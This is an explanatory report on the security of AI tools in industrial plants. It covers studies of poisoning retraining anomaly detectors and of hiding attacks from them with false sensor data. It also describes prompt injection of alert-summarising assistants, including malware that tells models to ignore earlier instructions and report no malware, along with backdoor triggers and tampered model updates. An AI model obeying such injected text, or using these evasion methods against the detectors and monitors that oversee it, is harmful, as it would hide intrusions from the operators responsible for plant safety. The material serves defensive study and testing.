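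Few attackers know enough about a process to corrupt its data so carefully. Help Net Security contrasts fast16 with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, which deleted itself because of an error in its code. Even without that error, the part meant to raise chlorine levels would only have added text to a file. This lack of expertise probably limits sensor falsification too, since an attacker needs to know how a plant's readings should change together. AI may make that easier to learn.

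### How retraining can hide a slow change

A detector that retrains can fail even if every reading is true. In an invented example, a tank's level is normally 50 cm, and the detector raises an alarm if the level is at least 3 cm from its baseline. The model retrains at the end of each week, taking the latest level as its new baseline. If the level rises steadily by 2 cm a week, it is never more than 2 cm from the baseline, so the detector never raises an alarm. A separate alarm sounds only when the level passes a fixed limit of 60 cm.

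| Week | Level at end of week | Baseline during week | Difference | Detector | Fixed limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52 cm | 50 cm | 2 cm | Silent | Silent |
| 2 | 54 cm | 52 cm | 2 cm | Silent | Silent |
| 3 | 56 cm | 54 cm | 2 cm | Silent | Silent |
| 4 | 58 cm | 56 cm | 2 cm | Silent | Silent |
| 5 | 60 cm | 58 cm | 2 cm | Silent | Silent |
| 6 | 62 cm | 60 cm | 2 cm | Silent | Alarm |

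The detector would raise no alarm as long as the level moved less than 3 cm between retrainings. After 20 weeks, the level would be 90 cm, and the change since the last retraining would still be 2 cm. Without retraining, the same detector would have raised an alarm in week two, when the level reached 53 cm. But it would also have raised one if engineers had decided to keep more water in the tank.

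The fixed limit works because an engineer set it from the tank's design and the model can't change it. It wouldn't help if the level were slowly falling, so the tank would need a low limit too. It also wouldn't help if an attacker kept the reported level at 50 cm while the tank filled. And if the limit were part of the controller's program, an intruder could disable it, as happened to alarms in the 2026 attacks. A float switch with its own wiring would be much harder to disable over the network.

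### The poisoning study by Kravchik and colleagues

An attacker can exploit retraining by deliberately changing the data a detector learns from, which is called poisoning. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the attacker only chooses inputs for a finished model. Kravchik and colleagues studied poisoning because evasion can be very hard for an attacker who controls just some of the sensors and wants to cause serious damage. They believed theirs was the first study of poisoning attacks on neural-network detectors that retrain on a plant's data.

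The detector was a small autoencoder that raised an alarm when the largest error among the sensors stayed above a threshold for a set time. It retrained on new readings together with some older ones, but left out any that had set off an alarm. The attacker therefore had to keep every false reading close enough to normal to avoid detection, while gradually changing what the model learned.

The researchers assumed that the attacker could falsify one sensor's readings, and that the controller and the detector received the same false values. They also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, including its learned parameters and when it retrained. Few intruders would know this much, but the researchers argued that the assumption was realistic because states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems.

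The researchers tried two ways of generating false data. One moved the readings towards the planned attack in the largest steps the detector would accept. The other calculated which changes to the training data would most reduce the detector's error on the attack. They tested both on artificial wave patterns and then on data from SWaT.

The SWaT tests used seven attacks with false tank levels, four of which could drain a tank and three of which could make one overflow. Each detector received only the three or four signals most relevant to the attack. The dataset doesn't record the true levels during the original attacks, so the attacks were recreated by changing normal data.

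With the first method, the poisoned detector missed six of the seven attacks whether it examined 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time. It missed the other attack, a slow false drop in a tank's level, only when it examined two readings at a time. The second method did worse on SWaT and never hid one of the attacks. These results include three attacks for which the researchers set a stricter threshold to make the task harder.

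The first method needed between 1 and 39 poisoned samples for each attack it hid. Each sample was a stretch of false data long enough to follow the plant's normal cycle, and the detector retrained after each step. If a plant retrained its detector once a week and each sample needed its own retraining, 39 samples would take about nine months. In that time, an operator might notice the false readings, or an ordinary change in the plant might undo their effect.

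The researchers tested three defences, the first of which was a lower alarm threshold. At the original threshold of 0.2, one or two samples were enough to hide either of two slow attacks. At 0.1, one attack took up to 11 samples to hide, and neither method could hide the other attack from a detector that examined ten or more readings at a time. The threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on SWaT, but normal operation in a real plant may vary more than it did in the eleven days of testbed data.

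The second defence was to have the detector examine more readings at once. The attacker then generally needed more samples, but detection was slightly worse. The average F1 score across all of SWaT's attacks fell from 0.846 with one reading at a time to between 0.824 and 0.831 with 10 to 40.

The third defence used two detectors, one examining 2 readings at a time and the other 22, and raised an alarm if either found a problem. For the larger of two attacks on artificial data, the attacker needed 8 samples to fool the first detector, 5 to fool the second and 62 to fool both together. The researchers did not test this combination on SWaT.

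These defences mostly slowed the attack. On artificial data, an attacker with unlimited time could hide any attack that didn't require values outside the range the network could produce. The study shows that poisoning can work under conditions that favour the attacker, but it covered only autoencoders and included no test on a working plant, and generating the false data took too long for a real-time attack.

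By 2025, concern about poisoning had spread beyond researchers. In December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC told operators to protect their data from "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning" and to include AI systems in a data-integrity programme. In a Nozomi Networks press release of July 2026, Tom Sego of BlastWave claimed that attackers were already using AI to poison models that automate networks. BlastWave sells protection against such attackers. Neither the guidance nor the press release identifies an industrial detector that an attacker has poisoned.

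The same guidance recommends ongoing model updates, which give an attacker more chances to influence the models. The agencies also recommend validating models in a simulated environment before deployment and monitoring them for manipulation. But a test with ordinary data could miss a poisoned model like the detector in Kravchik and colleagues' study, which had to keep working normally on everything except the planned attack.

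### Why few practitioners blame poor data

These concerns seem to conflict with the SANS survey on AI threats. Help Net Security reported that hardly any respondents said poor data quality limited their use of AI in defence. Perhaps people who work with plant data every day find it good enough, and outsiders worry too much.

The finding is evidence that bad data don't usually stop plants from adopting AI. It is much weaker evidence that the data are good, because respondents named the main limits on adoption, and some may never have tested their data. The staff in Weiss's example only suspected a problem with their sensors until someone measured the signals.

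Data quality usually means that data are complete, accurate and consistent enough to use, while data integrity in security means that nobody has altered them without permission. An attacker can send a smooth, gapless series of false tank levels that would pass most quality checks. Weiss's *A change for the better* makes a related distinction between a measurement's accuracy and its origin. A reading attributed to a well-calibrated sensor may have come from somewhere else, and proof of a reading's origin doesn't show that the sensor works.

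Nearly two-thirds of practitioners in Takepoint's survey expressed concern when asked about attacks. Takepoint asked different people a different question, so the two results can't be compared directly. But both could be true if most respondents think their data are usable and still worry that someone could tamper with them. Some of the SANS respondents who doubted whether they could trust AI may also have been thinking of its data.

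Help Net Security gives no percentage for "hardly anyone". The SANS Institute seems to have expected a different answer, since its announcement of its October webcast listed "data quality constraints" among the limits on adoption that the session would cover. The survey gives reason not to treat poor data as the main obstacle to using AI, but it doesn't show whether a given plant's readings are accurate.

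### Checking the data

The most direct way for a plant to check its data is with an independent measurement. Control's *IEEE paper on process sensor monitoring* describes a project in which engineers collected raw sensor currents on a local network with no connection to the OT network, where malware on the plant's other networks could not reach them. Comparing these currents with the operators' display could reveal that someone had changed the values in between. It would not reveal a fouled or malicious sensor, because that sensor's current is already false.

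A second sensor can help with that, but only if it fails for different reasons. Kravchik and colleagues argue that redundant sensors protect against faults but not targeted attacks, because they usually share the same location, protection and supplier. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that staff check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. At the water tank, a technician could read a gauge on the side and catch a false level that every networked system had accepted, but only when someone checked the gauge.

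Physical-consistency checks work continuously and need no new equipment. For example, GeCo's equation for SWaT's first tank predicts the level from the inflow and outflow. A false level that rises by a millimetre a second can quickly conflict with the flow readings. But a rise of 2 cm a week is about 0.00003 millimetres a second, far below the error of 0.2 that the earlier example allowed.

Adding up the flows over the whole week wouldn't solve this. At an inflow reading of 2.5, GeCo's equation implies that enough water enters in a week to raise the level by about 290 metres if none flowed out. A 1% error in the flow meter would therefore amount to 2.9 metres, which would hide a change of 2 cm. A consistency check can also fail if an attacker falsifies the flow readings to match the level.

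To catch slow changes, a plant can require a person to review retraining. Automatic filtering isn't enough, since Kravchik's detector already rejected any data that set off an alarm. A better rule would compare each new baseline with the one that engineers originally approved. In the tank example, pausing retraining once the total change exceeded 5 cm would trigger a review in week three, and the reviewer could ask whether anyone had meant to raise the level.

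A plant with SWaT's 51 values that retrained weekly would have more than 2,600 baseline changes to review each year, so reviewers would probably check only the largest. They could also approve a false change that came with a plausible explanation. If an intruder was already present when the plant recorded its first baseline, comparing later baselines with it wouldn't expose the problem. Backups have the same weakness, so the FBI, CISA and partner agencies tell plants to check them for malicious logic before restoring them.

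Signing data would let the receiver check where it came from. The sending device uses a secret key to calculate a code from each reading, and the receiver checks that the code matches. Someone who changes the reading on the way can't produce a matching code without the key. If the message also includes the time, the receiver can reject an old reading that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

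A signature can't show that a reading is true. A fouled sensor would sign its wrong values, and so would a controller running an attacker's program. Older sensors may be unable to sign readings, so the plant would have to sign them at a controller or gateway, leaving the cable from the sensor unprotected. For a small utility, regular calibration and a separate float switch would probably cost less than replacing its sensors, and would also catch some accidental faults that signatures miss.

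## How attackers could manipulate the models

A digital signature can prove where a reading came from, but it doesn't protect the model that interprets the reading. The access an attacker needs to manipulate that model depends on the method. Evasion usually needs the most access to the plant, because the attacker has to change data there while an attack is under way. Prompt injection may need only a way to get text into a log or an email. Tampering with a vendor's models or updates may need no access to the plant, but the attacker has to get into the vendor's systems.

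### Hiding an attack from a detector

An attacker trying to evade a process detector may be able to change only some of the data it reads. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) tested how much this constraint affects evasion, mainly against an autoencoder. Their attacker could change readings in transit from the controllers to the supervisory system. The controllers still had the true values, so the false readings served only to hide an attack.

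The team used data from two water systems. The simulated BATADAL network has 43 values, and the team re-created its 14 attacks because the original data already included some concealment. The WADI testbed produced 82 values a second, and its data included 15 attacks. Even before any manipulation, the detector missed 40% of the attack records on BATADAL and 32% on WADI.

One attacker replayed old, normal readings. Another knew the detector's model and threshold and searched for values the detector would classify as normal. A third knew only the general type of detector, but had recorded normal traffic and used it to train a separate model that made abnormal readings look normal. The table shows the detector's recall when each attacker could change every value, and when each could read every value but change only those from one controller.

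| Attacker | BATADAL, all values | BATADAL, one controller | WADI, all values | WADI, one controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No concealment | 60% | 60% | 68% | 68% |
| Replays old readings | 0% | 36% | 7% | 64% |
| Knows the detector | 14% | 34% | 7% | 12% |
| Has recorded normal data | 14% | 34% | 31% | 36% |

The results for one controller are more relevant to a large water system, where a pumping station may be kilometres from the reservoir and an intruder may reach only one of them. Replay was unreliable there because the old readings could conflict with the true ones from elsewhere. In some BATADAL tests, replaying part of the data made the detector catch more of the attack than it did without replay.

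Knowing the detector helped attackers much more on WADI than on BATADAL. An attacker with that knowledge could cut recall on WADI to 12% by changing four of its 82 values. One who didn't know the detector and could read only one controller's data left recall at 45%. Keeping the detector's settings secret and limiting who could read the plant's traffic would therefore have made evasion harder, but not prevented it.

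The attacker also needed only about 16 hours of normal WADI data to train a model that cut the detector's recall to 24% when the attacker could change every value. The same approach worked on BATADAL against two other types of neural network, so switching to either of them would not have solved the problem.

In a live test on WADI, the detector caught four of five staged manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when they were. The attacker controlled all the readings, and the team simulated replacing them. Calculating false values from the recorded data took about five milliseconds on average, while the detector took a reading every ten seconds.

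The live detector raised two false alarms in seven hours of normal operation, equivalent to about 2,500 a year. At that rate, operators might have started ignoring its alarms before any attacker tried to deceive it.

### Simple false signals

A year later, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested whether an attacker has to understand the process. They replaced the readings during attacks with simple signals: a constant equal to the sensor's average, random values with the sensor's usual average and spread, or old readings. None of these required a model of the plant or knowledge of the detector's threshold. The table shows recall for four detectors when every value they used was false.

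| Detector | Data | No concealment | Constant | Random | Old readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PASAD | One SWaT level sensor | 63% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Learned rules | 43 BATADAL values | 47% | Under 1% | 49% | 1% |
| Prediction from past readings | One BATADAL pressure sensor | 28% | 0% | 31% | Under 1% |
| Classifier using two points in time | Three values from a SWaT simulator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

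A flat line could fool the detector because many readings stay constant for a while in normal operation, and many of the learned rules applied only when something changed, such as a pump starting. If nothing appeared to happen, the detector had no rule to check. Falsifying four of the 43 values cut its recall to about 1%.

The classifier did better because it compared several sensors with each other and compared their values 100 time steps apart. When Erba and Tippenhauer removed either comparison, at least one of the simple signals cut recall to zero. With both in place, recall was still 77% when an attacker replayed old readings for two of the three sensors. A buyer could ask whether a product checks both how readings change over time and how readings from different sensors relate to each other.

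GeCo was not part of the test, but it makes both kinds of check. In the earlier example, it predicted that the level in SWaT's first tank would rise by 0.489 millimetres a second. With the same allowance and threshold, a frozen level reading would set off an alarm after 32 seconds. To avoid the alarm, an attacker would have to falsify the flow readings too.

The four results may not apply exactly to the original detectors. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of them and could not reproduce the published results for the rule-based one on SWaT or WADI. They also had to estimate PASAD's threshold from a graph. The classifier's perfect original score came from a simulator with only three sensor values, which is much easier to monitor than a whole plant.

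Erba and Tippenhauer thought a human operator would easily notice these signals. A level that never moves looks odd on a chart, especially if a pump is running. This is a good reason to keep people watching the readings as well as the alarms, but watching won't always work. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 101 studies, describes a later attack that altered the shape of sensor curves to deceive both operators and the models that estimate quantities a plant can't measure directly.

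### Small changes and fixed rules

Many plants also have fixed rules that compare sensor readings with the states of valves and pumps. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an attacker could get past such rules and a neural-network detector at the same time. The detector predicted the next readings from earlier ones and added up its prediction errors over time. The attacker was an insider who knew everything about the detector and could alter data between the sensors and the controllers.

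The insider tried to make attacks look normal and normal operation look like an attack. They changed sensor values by 1% or 10% and, in some tests, also changed the reported states of valves and pumps. In the test with the most changes, the detector's accuracy fell from 89.40% to 28.84% on SWaT and from 71.36% to 32.23% on WADI.

The accuracy fell because of false alarms, not because the insider hid most of the attacks. Recall only fell from 86% to 84% on SWaT, and it rose from 70% to 95% on WADI. But the published scores imply that the detector flagged about 78% of the normal records on SWaT and nearly all of them on WADI. Such a detector would be useless to an operator, even though it would catch most of the attack records.

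The SWaT accuracy figures also aren't directly comparable, because Jia and colleagues recalculated which records counted as attacks after changing the data. Their scores imply that the share of attack records fell from about 60% to 11%. A milder test gives a fairer comparison because that share stayed at about 60%. In that test, changing only the sensor readings, by 1%, cut recall from 86% to 53%.

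SWaT has 23 fixed rules. One of them requires the inlet valve MV101 to be open 12 seconds after the tank level LIT101 falls to 500 millimetres or below. The rules were a good defence at first, catching 88% of the manipulated data, mostly because the data broke a single rule about two pumps.

The researchers then had the attacker search for valve and pump states that the rules would accept. The rules no longer caught the manipulated data, and the detector's accuracy was 39.56%. The attacker knew only whether each set of data passed, not what the rules were. In a working plant, every failed attempt could set off an alarm, so an attacker would probably need a private copy of the rule checker. Jia and colleagues did not investigate whether the manipulated data could lead to physical damage.

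### Training on manipulated data

One possible defence is adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated examples to the training data so that the model learns to recognise them. Jia and colleagues tried a related method, training separate classifiers to distinguish manipulated data from the originals, then testing them on other amounts and kinds of manipulation.

A random forest trained on 1% changes to the SWaT sensor readings was about 99% accurate in all four tests. When trained on 10% changes instead, it was 50% accurate on the 1% changes, no better than guessing. The results on WADI were better. Training on small changes would help a defender, but an attacker who knew this could try even smaller changes or a different method.

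Mustafa, Khan and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025). They generated 112,480 manipulated samples from SWaT's attack data and combined them with 410,400 records of normal operation. They trained three types of classifier on this mixture and tested them on the original attack file. The best models were 95% accurate.

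The 95% accuracy is misleading because most of the records were normal. One of the three classifiers flagged no attacks and still had an accuracy of 88%. The best one flagged 34,060 of the 53,900 attack records, or about 63%, and raised no false alarms on the 396,019 normal records.

The test data also wasn't fully independent of the training data. The model was trained on altered versions of attack records and then tested on the originals. A plant can't prepare for an unknown attack in this way. When Kus and colleagues left whole categories of attack out of training, their detectors often missed nearly all the attacks in those categories.

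The result also does not show that the model can resist an attacker who adapts. Mustafa and colleagues tested it on the ordinary SWaT attacks, not on new manipulations designed to get past the retrained model, and it still missed 37% of those attack records. Testing against an adaptive attacker matters because, in Jia's experiment with the fixed rules, a defence that caught 88% of the manipulated data failed once the attacker took it into account.

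Adversarial training is also hard to apply to the detectors in Erba's study. These learn only from normal operation, so Erba and colleagues argue that the defender has no attack examples to manipulate. A plant could still ask a vendor to let an independent team study the finished defence and try to get past it, then report how many staged attacks the product caught before and after the team adapted.

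### Text that an assistant treats as an instruction

A language model receives its instructions and the material it analyses as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but nothing enforces the distinction the way a firewall enforces a list of permitted connections. Filters and further training make prompt injection harder, but no known method stops it every time.

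Much of the text that a security assistant reads may come from outsiders. A system may log whatever username someone types in a failed login, and a web server may record the identifying text that a visitor's browser sends. Emails and file names can also contain text written by an attacker. A well-segmented plant network gives outsiders fewer chances to create such records, but an assistant in the business network may combine the plant's alerts with office logs.

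The effect depends on how staff use the assistant. Suppose a team receives 300 alerts a day and the assistant rates 280 of them as routine, so analysts read only the other 20 in full. If one of the 280 is about the earlier laptop, whose name is an instruction to the assistant, the original alert is still on the system but nobody reads it.

The analysts could also read 14 of the 280 routine alerts at random, which would give them a 5% chance of seeing the manipulated one. A fixed rule that shows them every alert about an unknown device would work much better, because the assistant couldn't change it. But the rule would create more work if contractors often connected new laptops.

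Malware authors have started to try prompt injection on security tools. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described malware that contained instructions for AI models to ignore their earlier instructions and report that they had found no malware. Check Point tested the malware on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the injected instructions.

The malware looked like an unfinished prototype, and its failure against two models that are now old is weak evidence of how well a more careful attacker would do. The test also had a model examine a malicious file, which is a different task from summarising hundreds of industrial alerts. Published tests of prompt injection against alert-summarising assistants are hard to find. Plant operators could test their own assistant by adding harmless instructions to copies of old alerts and checking whether its ratings change.

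### Tampering with models and updates

An attacker can also change the model itself or the software that runs it. Someone with access to the plant's monitoring server might replace the model file or raise the alarm threshold. An attacker with access to a vendor's systems could put the same change in an update that goes to many plants at once.

Tampering can be hard to notice if the model still seems to work. Kim and colleagues describe an attack on neural networks in connected devices that distorts the explanations for a model's decisions without changing the decisions. The attack doesn't require the training data. If a plant's detector had been altered like this, it might raise an alarm at the right time but send the technician to the wrong sensor, and a test that only counted alarms would not reveal the change.

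Other models behave normally until they receive a particular trigger. In one study in the survey, contaminating a small amount of training data produced a control model that broke its safety limits only when the trigger appeared. Such a model would probably pass a plant's tests on old data, because that data is unlikely to contain the trigger.

Some systems train one model across several sites, which share updates to the model but keep their raw data private. This could help a small utility that has too little data, but a dishonest participant could send harmful updates. According to Kim and colleagues, two studies found that a technique for protecting participants' privacy can also make harmful updates harder to detect.

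Attackers may also be able to copy a model. The survey describes researchers copying models by sending them many queries or by taking measurements from the hardware that runs them. A copy would let an attacker practise evasion without setting off alarms in the plant. In Erba's WADI tests with one controller, recall was 12% when the attacker knew the detector and 36% when the attacker did not.

A vendor can sign its updates so that customers can detect changes made in transit, but this doesn't help if an attacker changes the update before the vendor signs it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders added malicious code to a network-management product, and the company distributed it to thousands of customers in signed updates. The attack didn't depend on the product using AI, and AI security products could be compromised the same way because they also need updates.

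After each update, a plant could run the new model on a fixed set of recorded attacks and compare its alarms and explanations with those of the previous version. This would catch an update that made the detector worse, accidentally or deliberately, but could miss a hidden trigger. The plant could also keep the old version so that staff can go back to it. If the model runs only in the vendor's cloud, the plant may not know that it has changed.

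### What manipulation adds for an attacker with access

Someone who can rewrite sensor values already has deep access to a plant and may be able to do serious damage without touching an AI model. This is a strong objection to treating evasion as a major new risk. It applies best to Jia's insider, who could alter the data a controller receives and make it overfill a tank even if the plant had no AI.

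In the two studies by Erba and colleagues, the attacker could falsify the data the detector received to hide interference with the physical process, but needed another way to cause that interference. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, both changed the machines' speed and reported false values. Erba and Tippenhauer assume that attackers want to stay hidden so they can do more damage over time and cover their tracks.

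How much an attacker gains by evading detection depends on the speed of the attack. If a tank overflows in seven minutes and staff need ten to respond, hiding the attack makes no difference to the flood. Evasion helps far more if the attack wears out a pump over 60 days, because an alarm on the second day could prevent most of the damage.

An intruder with access to only part of a plant can also make attacks harder to detect. Comparing readings from the whole plant should help expose such an intruder, because someone at one pumping station can't change the readings at the others. On WADI, however, an attacker who could read all the traffic but change only one controller's values still cut the detector's recall by at least 32 percentage points, without replaying old readings.

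If an attacker deceives a plant's detector, the plant is often no worse off than it would be without one, provided it has kept its other safeguards. It can be worse off if staff have removed older alarms because they trust the detector, or if the attacker makes the detector raise false alarms that staff act on.

The objection is much weaker for prompt injection. An outsider who can get a username into a log may have no control over the plant, so influencing the assistant gives them a new capability. They would still need a way to cause harm, unless the assistant can act by itself. The main danger from a read-only assistant is that it hides an intrusion from the people who might have stopped it.

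How much an attacker gains by changing a model through a vendor's update depends on what the update can contain. An attacker who can add any code to the update may be able to take over the monitoring server, in which case changing the model mostly helps hide the attack. If the vendor sends only new model files and the plant's software can't run code from them, the attacker may be able to do nothing beyond altering the model.

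### Security products that attackers have deceived

The best-known case of an AI security product being deceived comes from office computing. In July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed they could get known malware past Cylance's AI-based antivirus, whose model was strongly biased towards files that resembled a particular video game. When they added text from the game to 384 malicious files, the product classified nearly 90% of them as safe, although they still worked as malware. Cylance then issued a fix.

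Researchers demonstrated this on a commercial product that companies relied on, but did not attack a customer. The trick was also easy to reuse because customers had the same model. A process detector that learns from one plant's data would be harder to attack this way, since values that fool it at one plant may look abnormal at another. Industrial companies that use a shared antivirus model or language model don't have that protection.

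Kim and colleagues argue that the risks of manipulated AI are "no longer theoretical", and cite Anthropic's November 2025 report that attackers had manipulated Claude into helping them spy on about 30 organisations. That case shows attackers can get a widely used model to do things its developer tried to prevent. But the attackers used the model to carry out attacks, and the case doesn't show that they deceived a product protecting a victim.

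There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker deceiving an AI security product in an industrial plant. This may be partly because few plants use such products widely, and partly because attackers have had easier targets, such as the exposed controllers attacked in the US this year.

A successful deception might also go unrecognised. If a detector raises no alarm during an attack, investigators may conclude that it wasn't good enough. To check whether it was deceived, they would need to rerun the exact model version on both the data it received and a separate record of the true readings. If it raised an alarm only on the true readings, someone or something had changed the data before it reached the model. Investigators could then look for signs that an attacker had chosen the values to avoid an alarm.

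## How much authority AI should have and what limits the damage

A plant can limit the harm from an AI tool that makes errors or has been manipulated by restricting what the tool can do. A detector that can only raise alarms can't close a valve, even if an attacker has manipulated it. But a tool that has to wait for a person may be too late to stop a fast attack.

### Four steps of authority

A security tool can have one of roughly four levels of authority. A tool that observes reads a copy of the plant's data and raises alarms. A tool that advises also suggests a cause or a response, such as disconnecting a laptop. A tool that acts after approval prepares a response and carries it out once a person agrees. A tool that acts alone responds without approval, though it may notify staff afterwards.

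The table gives examples of what unreliable outputs, corrupted data and manipulated models could cause at the water tank.

| Authority | Unreliable output | Corrupted data | Manipulated model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observing | False alarms teach staff to ignore the tool | A false level hides an overflow | An attacker keeps the readings just under the alarm threshold |
| Advising | A technician checks the wrong sensor while the tank fills | The tool suggests opening the inlet of a full tank | An assistant describes an intrusion as routine maintenance |
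| Acting after approval | An engineer approves cutting off a healthy controller | The engineer sees the same false level and approves opening the inlet | Injected text produces a plausible request to trust the attacker's laptop |
| Acting alone | The tool cuts off a healthy controller at night | The tool opens the inlet of a full tank | An attacker sets off false alarms so that the tool stops the plant |

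The potential harm from an AI tool generally grows with its authority because people have fewer chances to catch its mistakes. But the levels of authority are less distinct in practice. If an analyst follows every suggestion without checking it, a tool that only advises has almost the same power as one that acts alone. A plant can also give a tool more authority by accident. For example, a passive monitor might send its alerts to a firewall that automatically blocks the device named in each one. The combined system then acts without human approval, even though the vendor can still accurately describe the monitor as passive.

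To find such combinations, engineers have to trace what happens after an alert, through to the physical process. Few respondents to the Takepoint survey that Nozomi Networks publicised had done this.

### Harm from trusting a silent detector

Even a tool that only observes can make a plant less safe if staff treat a lack of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong. Suppose a technician reads the gauge on the side of the tank every 12 hours, and a manager cuts this to once a week after the plant installs a detector. If the detector missed a false level reading that started at a random time, an average of three and a half days would pass before anyone compared the reading with the gauge, instead of six hours.

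The larger the share of attacks a detector would catch, the more a month without an alarm should reassure staff. Suppose they think there is a 2% chance that someone is interfering with the tank this month, and the detector would catch 60% of such attacks. Leaving false alarms aside, a month without an alarm should lower their estimate to about 0.8%. If the attacker knows how to evade the detector, so that it would catch only 12% of attacks, the estimate should barely fall, to about 1.8%.

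CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills to run equipment without it. A plant could avoid this by keeping its older checks until tests with staged attacks show that the AI detector can replace them. Keeping them would reduce the savings from AI, a loss that matters most to small utilities, which have the fewest people to do the checks.

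### What the joint guidance recommends

The joint guidance that CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies published on December 3, 2025, covers authority in more detail. The nine agencies come from seven countries, and their guidance is voluntary. BP, Australian infrastructure operators and several security vendors, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to it.

The guidance has four principles:

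- understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely
- consider whether AI suits the intended use in OT
- set up governance and testing
- build in oversight and failsafes

These principles cover AI in OT generally. The agencies mention threat detection and autonomous defence as possible uses, but they don't set separate limits for security tools. Their worked example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. An engineer can take a day to review its predictions with little loss, but a day's delay could make a security alert useless. The agencies' advice on human oversight is therefore harder to apply to security than to maintenance.

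The agencies tell operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before anyone notices them. If an AI system only makes recommendations, operators can put them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. The agencies are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also recommend logging an AI system's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish its changes from an engineer's.

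The recommended failsafes let a plant return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. Operators should decide in advance how bad the AI's performance has to be before they switch, and their incident plans should include steps to bypass or replace it. For example, a plant might turn off automatic blocking if more than two blocks in a month prove to be mistakes. Staff would need to know that turning it off leaves the ordinary firewall rules in place.

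Testing should start on dedicated test equipment, move to more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then to the working plant. A detector that only observes can run safely alongside the existing alarms, but if a tool can act, engineers also have to test its responses. For example, if the tool blocks the connection between a controller and the operators' displays, engineers need to know whether the controller will keep a tank at a safe level by itself.

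How a plant shares data with an AI system greatly affects how much authority the system can have. CISA and ASD's ACSC want plant operators to know where their data is and who can use it, including vendors abroad. They prefer designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI lasting access back into it. If the link physically carries data only one way, an AI system in the cloud can observe and advise, but it can't act on the plant. This is a stronger limit than a setting in the AI software, because an attacker who takes over the software can't remove it. Operators who want an automatic response would have to run that part of the tool inside the OT network.

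The agencies also tell operators what to demand from vendors. Contracts should state what AI features and software components a product contains, where its models run and how the vendor may use the plant's data. The vendor should tell customers if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should ask whether the product works without a continuous internet connection, and they should be able to turn off its AI features. A large electricity company may be able to insist on all this, but a small water utility probably has to accept the standard contract. It could still use the list to choose between products.

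The guidance leaves some problems unsolved. The agencies note that current AI standards mostly suit office systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment. They recommend tools that explain AI decisions, but say it is an open question whether these tools are good enough for OT.

### AI that can write to control systems

Some industrial AI already has more authority than the people responsible for it realise. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that, in the SANS survey on AI threats, 26% of operational AI deployments had write-back, the ability to send data or commands to a control system, most of them through a cloud connection. Respondents weren't sure whether another 26% had it, so at most 48% were known not to.

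If the write-back figures apply to the 37% of organisations that had deployed or were piloting AI to automate or control production, about one organisation in ten had AI that could write to its control systems, and another one in ten didn't know whether its AI could.

These are mostly systems for running a plant, so the figures don't measure how often security tools have write-back. They matter for security because anyone who takes over such a system may be able to change the process without breaking into a controller. The same confusion could arise with a security tool that runs in a vendor's cloud.

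A typical system involves an AI platform, a cloud host and the automation vendor whose equipment it reaches. The confusion arises because, according to the SANS report, no single party documents whether the whole system can send commands. The platform's supplier might describe only its own software, for example, while the automation vendor describes an interface that accepts commands from any authorised account.

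A plant could test whether its AI system can change controller settings. An engineer could use the system's account to try to change a harmless value on a spare controller, then check the firewall's records for incoming connections from the cloud. If the AI doesn't need this write access, the plant should remove the permission from the account and block the connection. Turning off write access in the AI product's menu would be weaker protection, since a vendor update might turn it on again.

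Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty told Food Engineering that many AI-related breaches come from badly configured permissions or unmanaged interfaces between programs. The same article cites an IBM study in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those organisations lacked proper AI access controls. These were breaches of company systems. The article doesn't say how many of the organisations that reported no such breaches also lacked these controls, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how much the controls would have helped.

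### Checks between the AI and the controller

When a plant does need write-back, it can put limits on what the controller accepts. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends treating setpoints from an AI system like those that operators type in, by checking them against the equipment's specifications. According to Help Net Security, he would add four checks between the AI and the controller:

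- reject values outside the equipment's limits
- cap how fast a value can change
- flag values outside the normal operating range
- require a person to approve changes that affect safety

A hypothetical heater has an equipment limit of 80 °C, a normal range of 55 to 75 °C and a cap of 1 °C a minute on setpoint changes. If the AI proposes 95 °C, the check rejects it. If it proposes raising the setpoint from 60 to 78 °C, the check flags the change because 78 °C is within the equipment limit but outside the normal range. If the plant also treats the change as safety-related, a person has to approve it. The setpoint then takes 18 minutes to reach 78 °C, and an operator has 15 minutes to reverse the change before the setpoint leaves the normal range.

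The cap has to limit the total change over time, however many commands the AI sends. If it only limits each command to a change of 1 °C, an AI that sends a command every second could raise the setpoint by 18 °C in 18 seconds.

A value can also pass all four checks and still be a bad choice. For example, the checks might allow the AI's proposal of 70 °C for a product that spoils above 65 °C. Some values are dangerous only in combination, such as a high temperature with a high pressure, so checking each one separately isn't always enough.

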